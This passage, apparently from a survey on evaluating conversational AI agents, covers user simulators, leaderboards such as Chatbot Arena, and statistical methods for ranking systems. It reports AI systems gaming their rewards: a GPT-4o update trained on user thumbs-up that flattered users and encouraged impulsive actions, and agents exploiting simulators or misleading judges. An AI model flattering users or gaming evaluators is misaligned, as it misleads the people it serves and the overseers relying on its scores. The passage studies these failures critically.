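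Alcobaça and colleagues report a Kendall correlation of 0.67 for Snowglobe. This is the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order, here 5/6 − 1/6. Two unrelated rankings of four items would agree at least this well one time in six. Two of the paper's authors work for the company that makes Snowglobe. The scores came from a judge rather than from customers.

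The bank also ran live experiments that measured what customers did. It used Snowglobe to compare 29 configurations of a successor agent, chose one based on the open-weight model Qwen3.5, and refined its prompt. In a live test against the existing GPT-5.2 version, the new agent raised the share of customers who finished without asking for human support by 8.8 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction. Simulation had therefore found a good candidate, but the bank didn't test the other configurations on customers in this experiment, so nobody knows whether the chosen one was the best.

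### Realistic simulators and accurate rankings

A simulator that resembles people does not necessarily rank agents the way people do. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared six simulators using 351 real sessions in which people worked with agents on websites, games and other projects. One of Dou and colleagues' simulators came closest to the ranking of agents based on real users' reactions, but a different one, designed by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, best reproduced how users behaved and what they wanted.

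Their ranking has a weakness of its own. A language model labelled each user reaction, and an agent's score was

(accepted + stopped − corrected − rejected) / number of reactions

Every session ends with a stop, which counts in the agent's favour. The agent therefore scores higher when a user gives up at once than when a user stays to ask for corrections.

The same researchers also deliberately introduced ten faults into a simulator, each in a separate version, to test whether existing checks of simulator quality would detect them. In one version, the simulated user excused one particular agent's mistakes and gave it warmer feedback. This kind of fault distorts rankings, but none of the four sets of checks from earlier work detected it. One set, adapted from the *Sim2Real Gap* study, missed all ten faults. It compares average habits, such as politeness and message length, which can look normal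 even when the simulated user favours one agent.

### When people use a model to answer questions

People can also do worse with a model than its benchmark score suggests when the task is simply to find an answer. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), Lee, Srivastava and colleagues introduced a framework called HALIE and tested four language models on five tasks, including crosswords, question answering and summarising. They found that the model that scored better on its own was not always better for the people using it.

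*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared models' accuracy on their own with people's accuracy when using them. It tested GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on 396 questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects. Either the model answered the question directly, or a person answered it after talking to the model. Across more than 7,000 conversations, a model's accuracy on its own was a poor predictor of people's accuracy with it, and the two differed significantly in maths, physics and moral reasoning. The study provides little evidence about rankings because it tested only two models.

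The largest loss appeared in a randomised trial of medical advice, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, such as call an ambulance or see a doctor. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while the control group could use any source they liked.

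| | Models alone, on average | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group on either question. A model tested alone received the whole description, but when a person used it, it received only what that person thought to mention. The person then had to decide which parts of the answer to trust. Tests in which a language model played the patient did not predict these failures, so they would not have been an adequate substitute for tests with real people.

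### How much of this is due to tuning

The medical trial is strong evidence of a validity problem, in that the score did not measure what people could achieve with the model. It is not evidence of Goodhart's law, because the researchers prepared the scenarios for the trial and no developer could have trained a model on them. The gap arose because the two tests required different things. The same applies to Zhou, Sun and colleagues' results, since an agent can benefit from a cooperative customer without any training on τ-bench.

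Developers can tune agents to τ-bench because its tasks have been public since 2024, and newer models may have seen them in training. Seshadri and colleagues chose GPT-4o partly because it came out a month before the benchmark. They warn that Claude Sonnet 4.5's high success rate as a customer could reflect greater ability or exposure to the tasks. Some developers use RL to train agents for this kind of conversation and then report τ-bench scores, as in *MUA-RL* (2025), but this differs from training on the test tasks.

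In the best-documented case of tuning, the benchmark was adjusted using one of the models it ranked. Yao and colleagues revised the customers' instructions by watching GPT-4 Turbo attempt the tasks, and they ran each shop task more than 40 times with it to find those it rarely or never solved. They acknowledge that this may have introduced a bias. An instruction that confused GPT-4 Turbo was more likely to be fixed than one that confused only another model, which could have helped GPT-4 Turbo in the ranking. It still came second in the shop tasks, scoring 57.7% to GPT-4o's 61.2%.

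Each of the 2026 τ-bench studies tested only one agent with people, so neither can show whether performance drops more for agents tuned to simulated customers than for other agents when people replace the simulated customers. Showing this would require a before-and-after comparison like the one Suh and colleagues ran with writing assistants.

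## Training on ratings from real users

Systems trained on stored conversations, simulators or judge models have exploited the differences between these substitutes and real users. Training on the behaviour and opinions of real users needs no substitute. This approach has worked for small task-oriented systems, but in 2025 it contributed to a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew within days.

### NJFun

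An early success was NJFun, a telephone system at AT&T that helped callers find things to do in New Jersey. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2011; first published in 2002) describes how it was trained. NJFun needed an activity, a place and a time of day from each caller. In each of 42 situations it had two options, such as whether to ask an open question ("How may I help you?") or a narrow one, or whether to check what it had heard or move on. This gives 2⁴², or about four trillion, possible policies.

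In training, 54 employees held 311 conversations with a version that picked between its options at random. The reward was 1 if the system searched its database for exactly the activity, place and time in the caller's task, and −1 otherwise. The researchers used the logs to estimate how often each choice led to each next situation, then calculated the value of every choice:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

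Here R is the immediate reward and P is the estimated probability of reaching situation s′. This formula assumes the best available choice at every later step, unlike the similar one for Lubis and colleagues' critic. Callers had reacted to both options, so the estimates came from real responses. The best policy was to start with an open-ended question, ask narrower ones if that failed, and mostly ask for confirmation when the speech recogniser had low confidence.

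Another 21 employees then held 124 conversations with the learned policy.

| Measure | Random choices | Learned policy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed exactly (the reward) | 52% | 64% | 0.059 |
| Completion with partial credit (−1 to 3) | 1.72 | 2.18 | 0.029 |
| Details recognised correctly (0 to 3) | 2.48 | 2.67 | 0.038 |
| Caller's overall verdict (−1 to 1) | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
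| "It was easy to find the place" (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.39 | 0.98 |
| "I'd use NJFun regularly" (1 to 5) | 2.87 | 2.72 | 0.55 |

Completion rose by 12 points, just short of the usual threshold for significance. Two measures that nobody had optimised also improved, but both are closely related to the reward. Callers' opinions did not change significantly, so there is no sign that the policy raised completion while making calls worse for them, or that they liked it better.

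The gain also depended on callers' experience. Completion fell from 66% to 55% on the first two tasks, which could be chance, but rose from 46% to 69% on the last four. Singh, Litman and colleagues suggest that the policy suited experienced callers because most of the training conversations came from people who had already used the system twice. The early and late tasks also differed, which may explain part of the contrast.

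The learned policy did worse than its training data predicted. The estimated model gave it an average reward of 0.534, equivalent to completing 77% of tasks, but only about half of the expected gain appeared with new callers. This is probably regressional Goodhart, since the policy had the highest estimate among trillions of policies. It was still better than random choice, which is a weak baseline. The data were insufficient to show a difference between it and a simple policy that always asked open questions and always confirmed the answers.

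### Restaurant search with paid users

Researchers at the University of Cambridge trained telephone systems for restaurant search on conversations with paid workers, and found that objective checks of success and the workers' own ratings were both unreliable rewards. *Learning from Real Users* (Su, Vandyke and colleagues, 2015) reports that workers strayed from their assigned goal at least 20% of the time, so an objective check could record a failure even when the system had supplied everything the worker asked for. The workers' ratings were noisy, and earlier policies trained on such ratings had learned slowly and performed poorly.

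The group therefore trained only on conversations where the objective check and the worker's verdict agreed. This wasted many conversations, since a system needed about 850 to obtain 500 usable ones. It would also be impossible with real customers, whose goals nobody knows in advance. Su, Vandyke and colleagues replaced the check with a neural network that predicted success from the conversation alone, and the resulting policies did at least as well. Workers judged 89.5% of their conversations successful, compared with 84.9% for the filtered method.

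In *Continuously Learning Neural Dialogue Management* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016), the system first learned to imitate stored conversations and was then trained with RL on 200 conversations with workers, again filtered for agreement. Success rose from 94.5% to 98.2%, and the average quality rating from 3.97 to 4.04 out of 5. Each version had 110 test conversations, of which 104 succeeded before RL and 108 after. The gain of 3.7 percentage points has a margin of error of about five, so the result is compatible with no improvement. It also suggests that RL is unlikely to have done serious harm, at least as the workers judged it.

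These systems had little opportunity to exploit their users. NJFun could only choose between two prompts that its designers considered sensible, and the Cambridge system chose the type of reply while fixed templates supplied the wording, so neither could learn to flatter users. NJFun's reward and the filtered Cambridge rewards were also checked against the user's actual task. A large language model controls every word of its replies, and a thumbs-up from a member of the public has no such check.

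### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, who could rate any reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that had been trained with these ratings as an additional reward. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

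OpenAI trains its models by RL on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Adding a signal reduces the relative influence of the others. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on expected thumbs-up, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs-up makes up 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. At 50%, the flattering one does, by 0.75 to 0.65. OpenAI believes the update similarly weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

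Before the launch, the company had the following evidence.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, including maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by in-house experts | Some felt that the behaviour was "slightly off" |
| Evaluation of sycophancy | Not part of the launch process |

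The experts had not named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on these impressions. It released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April, early use had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

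The offline evaluations and the A/B test agreed, but the A/B test was not an independent check on the new reward because its metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model that had learned to earn approval would do well on a test that measured approval. The only pre-launch evidence against the update was the unease of the testers, who talked to the model at length with a standard of good behaviour in mind.

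This looks like the causal form of Goodhart's law. Good answers tend to please people, but making an answer more pleasing does not make it better. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, adds that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. Someone may reasonably like a single supportive reply and still be worse off after weeks of such replies.

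The case is good evidence that real users can give favourable ratings to a model that its own developer considers worse, but weaker evidence that the thumbs signal caused the change. The update also altered how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to produce the behaviour. Neither account reports a test of the same update without the thumbs signal, which would have isolated the signal's effect.

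### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into a ranking

Public votes also rank models from competing companies. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types any request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Ranking models by their share of wins would favour those that happened to face weak opponents, so the site uses the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each model i a positive strength πᵢ and assumes that

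P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A program then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. If A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, A's strength is 1.5 times B's, because 1.5 / (1.5 + 1) = 60%. Arena publishes strengths on a logarithmic scale where a 400-point gap is a tenfold ratio, so A leads by 400 × log₁₀ 1.5, or about 70 points. If B beats a third model, C, equally often, then A is 2.25 times as strong as C and should win 69% of votes between them, even if no user has compared the two directly.

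Visitors write their own requests, so developers can't simply memorise a test set. They can, however, learn what voters like.

In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with an Arena score of 1417, second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Willison noted in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", which differed from the model Meta had released. The experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. When Arena's organisers tested the released model, it ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The organisers said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

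Arena also publishes a ranking with style control, which adjusts scores for an answer's length and its number of headers, bold phrases and list items (LMSYS, 2024). With this adjustment, the experimental version fell only from second to fifth. Voters may therefore have liked other things about it, such as its tone, or its answers may have been better. The 30-place difference also exaggerates the contrast, because many models had nearly equal scores. The clearest fault was in the reporting, because developers who downloaded Maverick for its rank got a different model from the one voters had preferred.

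### Private variants and selective publication

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected a sample of Arena contests between January and March 2025 and found 27 anonymous models from Meta, all tested shortly before the Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. Providers could see their variants' scores privately and release only the best one. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

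To measure how much luck can affect a score, they submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Arena correctly replied that the first pair's scores were within each other's margins of error. With a 17-point gap, the higher-scoring model would win about 52% of contests between the two. But a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from this kind of error.

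The two sides disagree about how large the benefit is. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures for its simulation, with a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Arena objects that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. Arena's own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. Luck alone could plausibly produce a gain of that size. If 50 equally good models had 3,000 votes each, the highest score would be about 14 points too high on average.

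The simulation gives a larger figure because its variants also differ in real strength, and that part of the gain persists with new votes. Arena considers that part legitimate, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is fair if every developer can test variants privately. Arena says they can, and that its policy has been public since March 2024. Singh, Nan and colleagues found no academic laboratory testing private models and infer that only some providers knew about the option. They could not see the private scores, so nobody outside Meta and Arena knows how much Meta gained.

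In its first public reply, Arena stressed that it published scores only for models that providers released. Willison objected that this did not address the main criticism, because withholding the other scores hides the selection.

Frequent testing also gives developers data. Singh, Nan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. Past requests help predict future ones, since 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. To estimate the value of such data, the researchers trained three copies of a small model with different shares of it and tested each copy on MMLU and on Arena-Hard, whose 500 requests come from Arena.

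| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The experiment does not establish their conclusion that the gains are specific to Arena and may reflect overfitting. Training on open-ended requests should improve answers to such requests, but there is little reason to expect it to improve multiple-choice answers about chemistry or law. Arena also points out that Arena-Hard involves no human votes. A better test would have been whether people outside Arena preferred the model trained on more Arena data.

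Changes in what users ask can also distort Arena's rankings, regardless of how developers behave. The Bradley–Terry calculation assumes that models are compared under the same conditions, but the share of requests in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that Arena retired early is therefore ranked on an easier or simply different mix of requests from later models. In a simulation with four models, Singh, Nan and colleagues found that retiring one of them halfway through such a shift changed the ranking.

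### Leaderboards and user feedback by late 2026

Arena has since changed its rules, but not in the way Singh, Nan and colleagues wanted. They had asked it to publish every variant's score and to limit private testing, for example to three variants at a time. The newest version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets providers test multiple private variants, subject to capacity, and withdraw them. In 2025, LMArena, as the site was then called, marked a score as provisional only if the provider had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. Now every model tested anonymously has a preliminary score until it collects enough new votes after release.

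Arena also has a rule to prevent a repeat of the Maverick case. To get a score for an early release on the site, a provider must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if it differs. An April 2026 version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, let providers choose the standing instructions for their public models, but the newest version does not mention this. Arena now shows the best and worst rank that the margins of error allow next to each model's rank, so readers can see when two neighbouring models are effectively tied.

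The Arena leaderboard has become a large business that sells services to companies it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that annualised revenue from its paid evaluations reached $100 million in June 2026. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October, according to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026). The paid service uses visitors' feedback to give AI developers and other businesses a detailed analysis of how models perform. Arena also shares conversations from private tests with the models' developers to help them improve their models. This information makes it easier to train models for voters' preferences, though none of this is evidence that customers receive better ranks.

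Arena added an Alignment Index on 8 October 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*. IT之家 reports that the index measures whether a model does things the user did not ask for, attributes facts or statements to the wrong source, or falsely claims to have finished a task. A satisfied user could easily miss these faults, especially a false claim of success. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary ranking, and Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth.

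OpenAI still uses feedback from users but said in 2025 that it would weigh their long-term satisfaction heavily. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. The last change matters most for the April failure because it allows testers' judgement to override users' ratings. OpenAI announced these measures in two accounts, neither of which contains evidence of how well they work.

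### Separating a bad rating from a lucky one

New ratings from new users can show whether a high score was luck. NJFun's completion rate was estimated at 77% but was 64% when new callers tried it, and the higher of the two scores for Cohere's identical models would tend to fall back towards the lower one as votes accumulated. These are failures of selection, and the measure itself may be perfectly good. The correction is to score the chosen system again on data that wasn't used to choose it, which Arena tries to do with its preliminary scores.

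OpenAI's A/B test already included users who had not rated the model during training, and they liked it, so collecting new ratings would not have revealed the problem. The fault was in the rating itself, which rewarded agreement that OpenAI did not want. A larger A/B test would only have measured the same preference more precisely. Finding the problem required a different measurement, such as a test for sycophancy or the opinion of someone who was not looking for approval.

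The experimental Maverick could involve both failures. Meta tuned it to human preference, and it may also have been the luckiest of 27 variants. Selection can also produce a rating failure without RL. A developer who picks the top variant after only a few votes is partly selecting for luck. Very many votes remove that effect, so the developer reliably gets the variant voters like most, even if they like it for its flattery.

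## What evaluators can do

When a system ranks lower in a second evaluation than in the first, the evaluator has to find out whether training exploited the metric, the first score was high by chance, or the two tests gave the systems different information.

### Finding the cause of a changed ranking

Evaluators learn most by comparing the final system with the version saved just before optimisation, testing both on the corpus and with people. If RL raises corpus success from 60% to 80% and success with people from 55% to 57%, training helped a little, but the metric overstated the gain by 18 points. If success with people instead fell from 65% to 57%, training did harm. Testing only the final version would give 80% and 57% in both cases, so evaluators could not tell whether training had helped.

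Saving the earlier version takes almost no effort, but testing it takes as many human conversations as testing another system. With 400 conversations per version, a measured gain of 2 points has a margin of error of about 7 points. That is too imprecise to tell whether training helped people, but it rules out a gain as large as the 20 points measured on the corpus.

To check for unequal inputs, an evaluator can run every system on the stored dialogues twice, once with the annotated dialogue state and once with a predicted one. LaRL's 19-point lead over DAMD on the corpus shrank to about one point when both had the annotated state. A system without its own tracker needs a shared one, which can put it at a disadvantage if the two work poorly together.

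Published rankings should also include a margin of error for each rank. The usual method is the bootstrap, which ranks the systems on thousands of new samples, each drawn from the recorded conversations with repeats allowed and the same size as the original set. Alcobaça and colleagues applied it to their four versions of Nubank's agent. The version that did best with real customers came first in 96.7% of the samples from the Snowglobe simulator and in none of those from the plainly prompted simulator. The second simulator was consistently wrong, which the bootstrap can't detect because it measures only how much the ranking depends on which conversations the test happened to include.

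### How many conversations a comparison needs

For two success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of dialogues needed per system is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. To tell 60% from 65%,

n = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2275) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,470 dialogues per system.

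An evaluator needs about 350 dialogues per system to distinguish a 60% success rate from 70%, and about 80 to distinguish 60% from 80%. Takanobu and colleagues' human test used 100 dialogues per system, which is enough to reliably detect a difference from 60% of about 18 percentage points or more.

Most human evaluations are this small. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined 117 comparisons between a new model and the best earlier one, all from papers at a 2019 language-processing conference. In 69% of them, people rated 100 items or fewer. The larger studies reported smaller improvements, as you would expect if small studies are mostly published when luck has inflated their results. Ratings can require even larger samples than success rates. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites an estimate that detecting a one-point difference on a 100-point scale in machine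 translation takes 10,000 perfect judgments.

Giving both systems the same user goals reduces the number of dialogues needed, because a hard goal then lowers both scores and its effect on the difference partly cancels out. If the two systems' success on the same goal has a correlation of 0.3, about 1,030 goals are enough to tell a 60% success rate from 65%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) measured this effect on six sets of human-rated translations and found that using different inputs for each system raised the variance of the difference by 16% to 181%. The benefit of shared goals may be smaller in dialogue, where different people usually talk to each system.

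### Choosing the best run and filtering the field

The best score from several runs tends to overstate a system's performance because it is partly luck. On 1,000 stored dialogues, a success rate near 70% has a standard error of 1.45 percentage points. If ten runs are equally good and their scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest score will be on average 1.54 standard errors, or about 2.2 points, above the true rate. With fifty runs, it will be on average 2.25 standard errors, or about 3.3 points, too high. The bias is smaller if all the runs use the same test set, because they then share part of the error.

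Evaluators can correct for this, as on Arena, by scoring the chosen run again on fresh data. This is harder with a public benchmark. Researchers have used the same set of about 1,000 MultiWOZ test dialogues since 2018, so a method can become popular partly because it happens to suit those dialogues.

Human tests are expensive, so organisers often admit only the systems that do best on an automatic score. Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, warn that this can eliminate the system people would have liked most. ConvAI2 had seven places for 23 teams, so if the automatic scores had been unrelated to quality, the best system would have had a 70% chance of being excluded. In Ji and colleagues' test of ten chatbots, BLEU had a correlation of −0.88 with people's ratings, so filtering by BLEU would have kept mostly the worst ones.

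Filtering also makes a metric look worse than it is, because the remaining systems have similar scores. If a metric correlates at 0.6 with quality across all entrants and both are normally distributed, the correlation among the top 30% by metric score is only about 0.36. Organisers can measure both effects by reserving a few places in the human test for randomly chosen systems that the filter rejected.

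### Keeping the test separate from the training

A score is more convincing if nobody used it to train the system or to choose which version to publish. Readers can judge this only if developers disclose the training data, the reward, the exact simulator and judge models, the measure they used to select the final version, and the number of versions they tried. Lubis and colleagues reported that LAVA+PLAS had learned from a critic, so readers can discount its high score from a similar critic.

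The held-out measure should also have different weaknesses from the reward. A second language model may share the first one's weaknesses, as GPT-4.1 did when it gave high scores to an assistant that had learned to mislead another judge. Persuasive wording is less likely to affect a database check, and a person who reads 50 conversations can notice a fault that nobody thought to measure.

A second measure can also show when to stop training. Zhao and colleagues used perplexity this way in their reward curve, to show when a higher reward came with worse language. A developer could also run 1,000 conversations with a second simulator at each check. If success is near 95%, the difference between two checks has a margin of error of about two points. A reasonable rule is to stop when success falls more than two points below its best value at two checks in a row, and return to the best version.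 This rule would probably have stopped Kreyssig and colleagues' longer training runs, in which success fell by 3.3 points with the second simulator while it rose with the first.

No study covered here has tested such a rule with people, and the rule only catches failures that affect the second measure. Once the second measure is used to choose which version to keep, it is no longer independent, so the final result has to come from a third measure.

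### Testing a simulator with systems of known quality

Before relying on a simulator's rankings, an evaluator can check whether it correctly ranks systems whose order is already known. *Metaphorical User Simulators for Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2023) creates such systems by weakening a version of SOLOIST, and calls each set of variants a tester. One tester cuts the system's memory of the conversation from 15 sentences to three or one. Another removes 60% or 90% of the keywords from its database searches, and a third trains it on 10% or 1% of the dialogues.

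The simulator converses with the intact system and both damaged versions, using the same goal each time. It rates each conversation by averaging task success and predicted satisfaction, and ties go to the shorter conversation. The simulator's score is the share of goals for which it puts all three systems in the right order. Guessing would give 16.7%. The table shows the results on MultiWOZ. MetaSim, Sun and colleagues' own simulator, looks up similar past dialogues before choosing the user's next action.

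| User | Limited memory | Weaker search | Less training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-based simulator | 16.9% | 17.3% | 19.5% |
| Plain T5 model | 30.8% | 37.2% | 32.8% |
| MetaSim | 33.2% | 40.1% | 35.2% |
| People | 43.6% | 40.5% | 42.5% |

People got the order right less than half the time because a single conversation with each system is little evidence. Their average satisfaction ratings still put the systems in the expected order in all three testers, though the two versions with weaker search were nearly tied. A simulator with a low score needs many conversations to separate the systems, and if its score is at chance level, more conversations may not help. The agenda-based simulator scored close to chance, but this was a poor version that completed its task in only 12% of conversations with the undamaged system, so there was little success to compare. On movie recommendation and Chinese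 customer service, every simulator scored within four points of chance.

Ranking systems with different faults is harder. Across all seven systems in the MultiWOZ testers, the rank correlation with human results, calculated from published success rates, is 0.86 for MetaSim and 0.54 for corpus success. Corpus success ranked the systems correctly within each tester but underestimated how much a short memory bothers people compared with a weak search. These figures are rough because people held only about 500 conversations.

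The method is limited mainly because the damage to the variants is severe and nobody trained them to exploit a simulator. An evaluator can add a variant that uses a known trick, such as reciting every detail in the database. If a simulator scores this variant above the same system without the trick, the simulator's scores are unreliable for systems trained with RL.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues designed ten faulty user simulators, which show how checks of a simulator can go wrong. In one, the simulated user approved broken work. VISTA, an earlier set of checks, ranked groups of these lenient users above groups of normal ones about 99% of the time, even on its best measure. In another, the user left too early. The team's own comparison of average behaviour missed this because their normal simulator talked for longer than real users, so cutting its conversations short made them look more realistic.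 Their full set of measures detected all ten faults, but the same team designed both the faults and the measures, so the measures could do worse on faults that others devise.

Snowglobe ranked Nubank's versions almost correctly even though its simulated customers wrote far more than real ones. Customers wrote 50 words or fewer in 89% of real conversations, compared with 22% of simulated ones. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) argues that a simulator should also reproduce which conversations fail and how. Two simulators can both match the success rate with people while one fails on refunds and the other on address changes. Only the one that fails where real conversations fail would help a developer find what to fix.

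Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare many agents, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and both easy and hard cases. They also advise using one set of human conversations to improve the simulator and another to evaluate it, for the same reason that developers separate training and test data.

### Correcting simulated scores with a few human ones

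An evaluator often has thousands of simulated conversations and a few hundred human ones. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, combines them. It starts from the fact that, over any set of goals,

average human result = average simulated result + average (human − simulated).

Simulation can estimate the first term on the right from many goals, and the second needs only the goals that people also attempted. If f is the simulated result for a goal and Y is the human one, the estimate is

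θ = (1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

The first sum covers N goals with only a simulated conversation, and the second covers n goals with both a simulated and a real one. If the n goals are a random sample and the simulated scores are too high by a constant amount, that error raises the first term and lowers the second equally, so the estimate is unbiased.

Suppose a system succeeds on 80% of 2,000 simulated goals. On another 200 goals, the outcomes with both kinds of user are as follows.

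| | Simulated user succeeds | Simulated user fails |
|---|---|---|
| Person succeeds | 120 | 4 |
| Person fails | 36 | 40 |

People succeeded on 62% of the 200 goals and the simulator on 78%, so the correction is −16 points and the estimate is 80 − 16 = 64%. The 200 goals were slightly harder for the simulator than the other 2,000, and the method adjusts for this. The variance of the estimate is

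Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n = 0.16/2,000 + 0.1744/200 = 0.00095

which gives a margin of error of 6.0 points, compared with 6.7 for the human results alone.

The gain is modest because the simulator and the people often disagree on individual goals. With more disagreement, the simulated scores would add more noise than they remove. To prevent this, the newer form of the method multiplies every f by a weight λ estimated from the data. Here the best weight is about 0.62, which gives an estimate of 63.2% with a margin of 5.6 points. A useless simulator would get a weight near zero, so the estimate would be essentially the human average.

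To compare two systems, Gao and colleagues apply the same formula to the difference between the systems' human scores on each input and the difference between their automatic scores. When automatic scores are plentiful, the share of human ratings saved is approximately the squared correlation between these two differences. A correlation of 0.5 saves about 25% of the ratings, and a correlation of 0.3 saves about 9%.

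The method therefore suits metrics that training may have made unreliable. If system A has learned to exploit the simulator, its simulated score is too high, but evaluators can use the human conversations with A to measure by how much. The exploit reduces the saving but doesn't bias the ranking. The correction applies only to the version that people tested, so further training makes it out of date. It also can't fix human ratings that measure the wrong thing, such as the approval that misled OpenAI.

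Gao and colleagues tested the method on machine translation. When they used only GEMBA, a metric based on a language model, their 95% intervals contained the true difference in human ratings about 30% of the time. Combining GEMBA with human ratings brought this close to 95%, with narrower intervals than human ratings alone. With few human ratings, though, the standard significance test can produce too many false positives, so they recommend a permutation test, which compares the observed result with the results of randomly swapping the two systems' scores.

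Researchers have also applied this approach to chatbots. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) uses GPT-5.2 to help estimate models' win rates in human votes. GPT-5.2 agreed with 68% of the votes. If there were no ties and both outcomes were equally common, that would mean a correlation of about 0.37 and a saving of only 13%. The paper therefore trains a classifier to predict which of GPT-5.2's choices people would agree with. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies the method to ranking evaluation, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, for small samples scored by model judges.

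### Reusing conversations with other systems

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new system would do from conversations that people had with other systems. The simplest form, importance weighting, gives more weight to logged conversations that the new system would have been likely to produce. If b is the old system's policy and π the new one's, the weight of a conversation is

w = Π π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ)

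where the product runs over the turns, aₜ is the logged reply and sₜ is the conversation before it. The estimated success rate is the average of w × R, with R equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. No user simulator is necessary. The probability of each user message is the same under both systems, so it cancels out of the ratio.

The weights multiply across turns, so they become more uneven as conversations get longer. Suppose the old system chose between two replies at random on every turn, and the new one picks the first reply 80% of the time. Each turn multiplies the weight by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 or by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The average factor is 1, but the average squared factor is (1.6² + 0.4²)/2 = 1.36, so after T turns the average squared weight is 1.36ᵀ. That is 8.6 after seven turns and 74 after fourteen. A few heavily weighted conversations then determine the result, and 1,000 logged conversations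 are only as informative as about 116 equally weighted ones if they have seven turns, or about 14 if they have fourteen. The problem is much worse for systems that write free text, since two systems rarely give the same sentence similar probabilities.

Jiang and colleagues designed an estimator called ENIGMA to make this practical for dialogue. It doesn't need the old systems' probabilities, which are often unknown. A network based on the pretrained language model RoBERTa learns a weight ζ for each logged conversation, and the estimate is the weighted average of the human scores:

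estimate = Σ ζᵢRᵢ / Σ ζᵢ

The network learns weights under which the situations that the logged replies lead to occur as often as they would if the new system were talking. To apply this condition to conversations of different lengths, Jiang and colleagues pad them all to the same length and join the end of each to the start of another.

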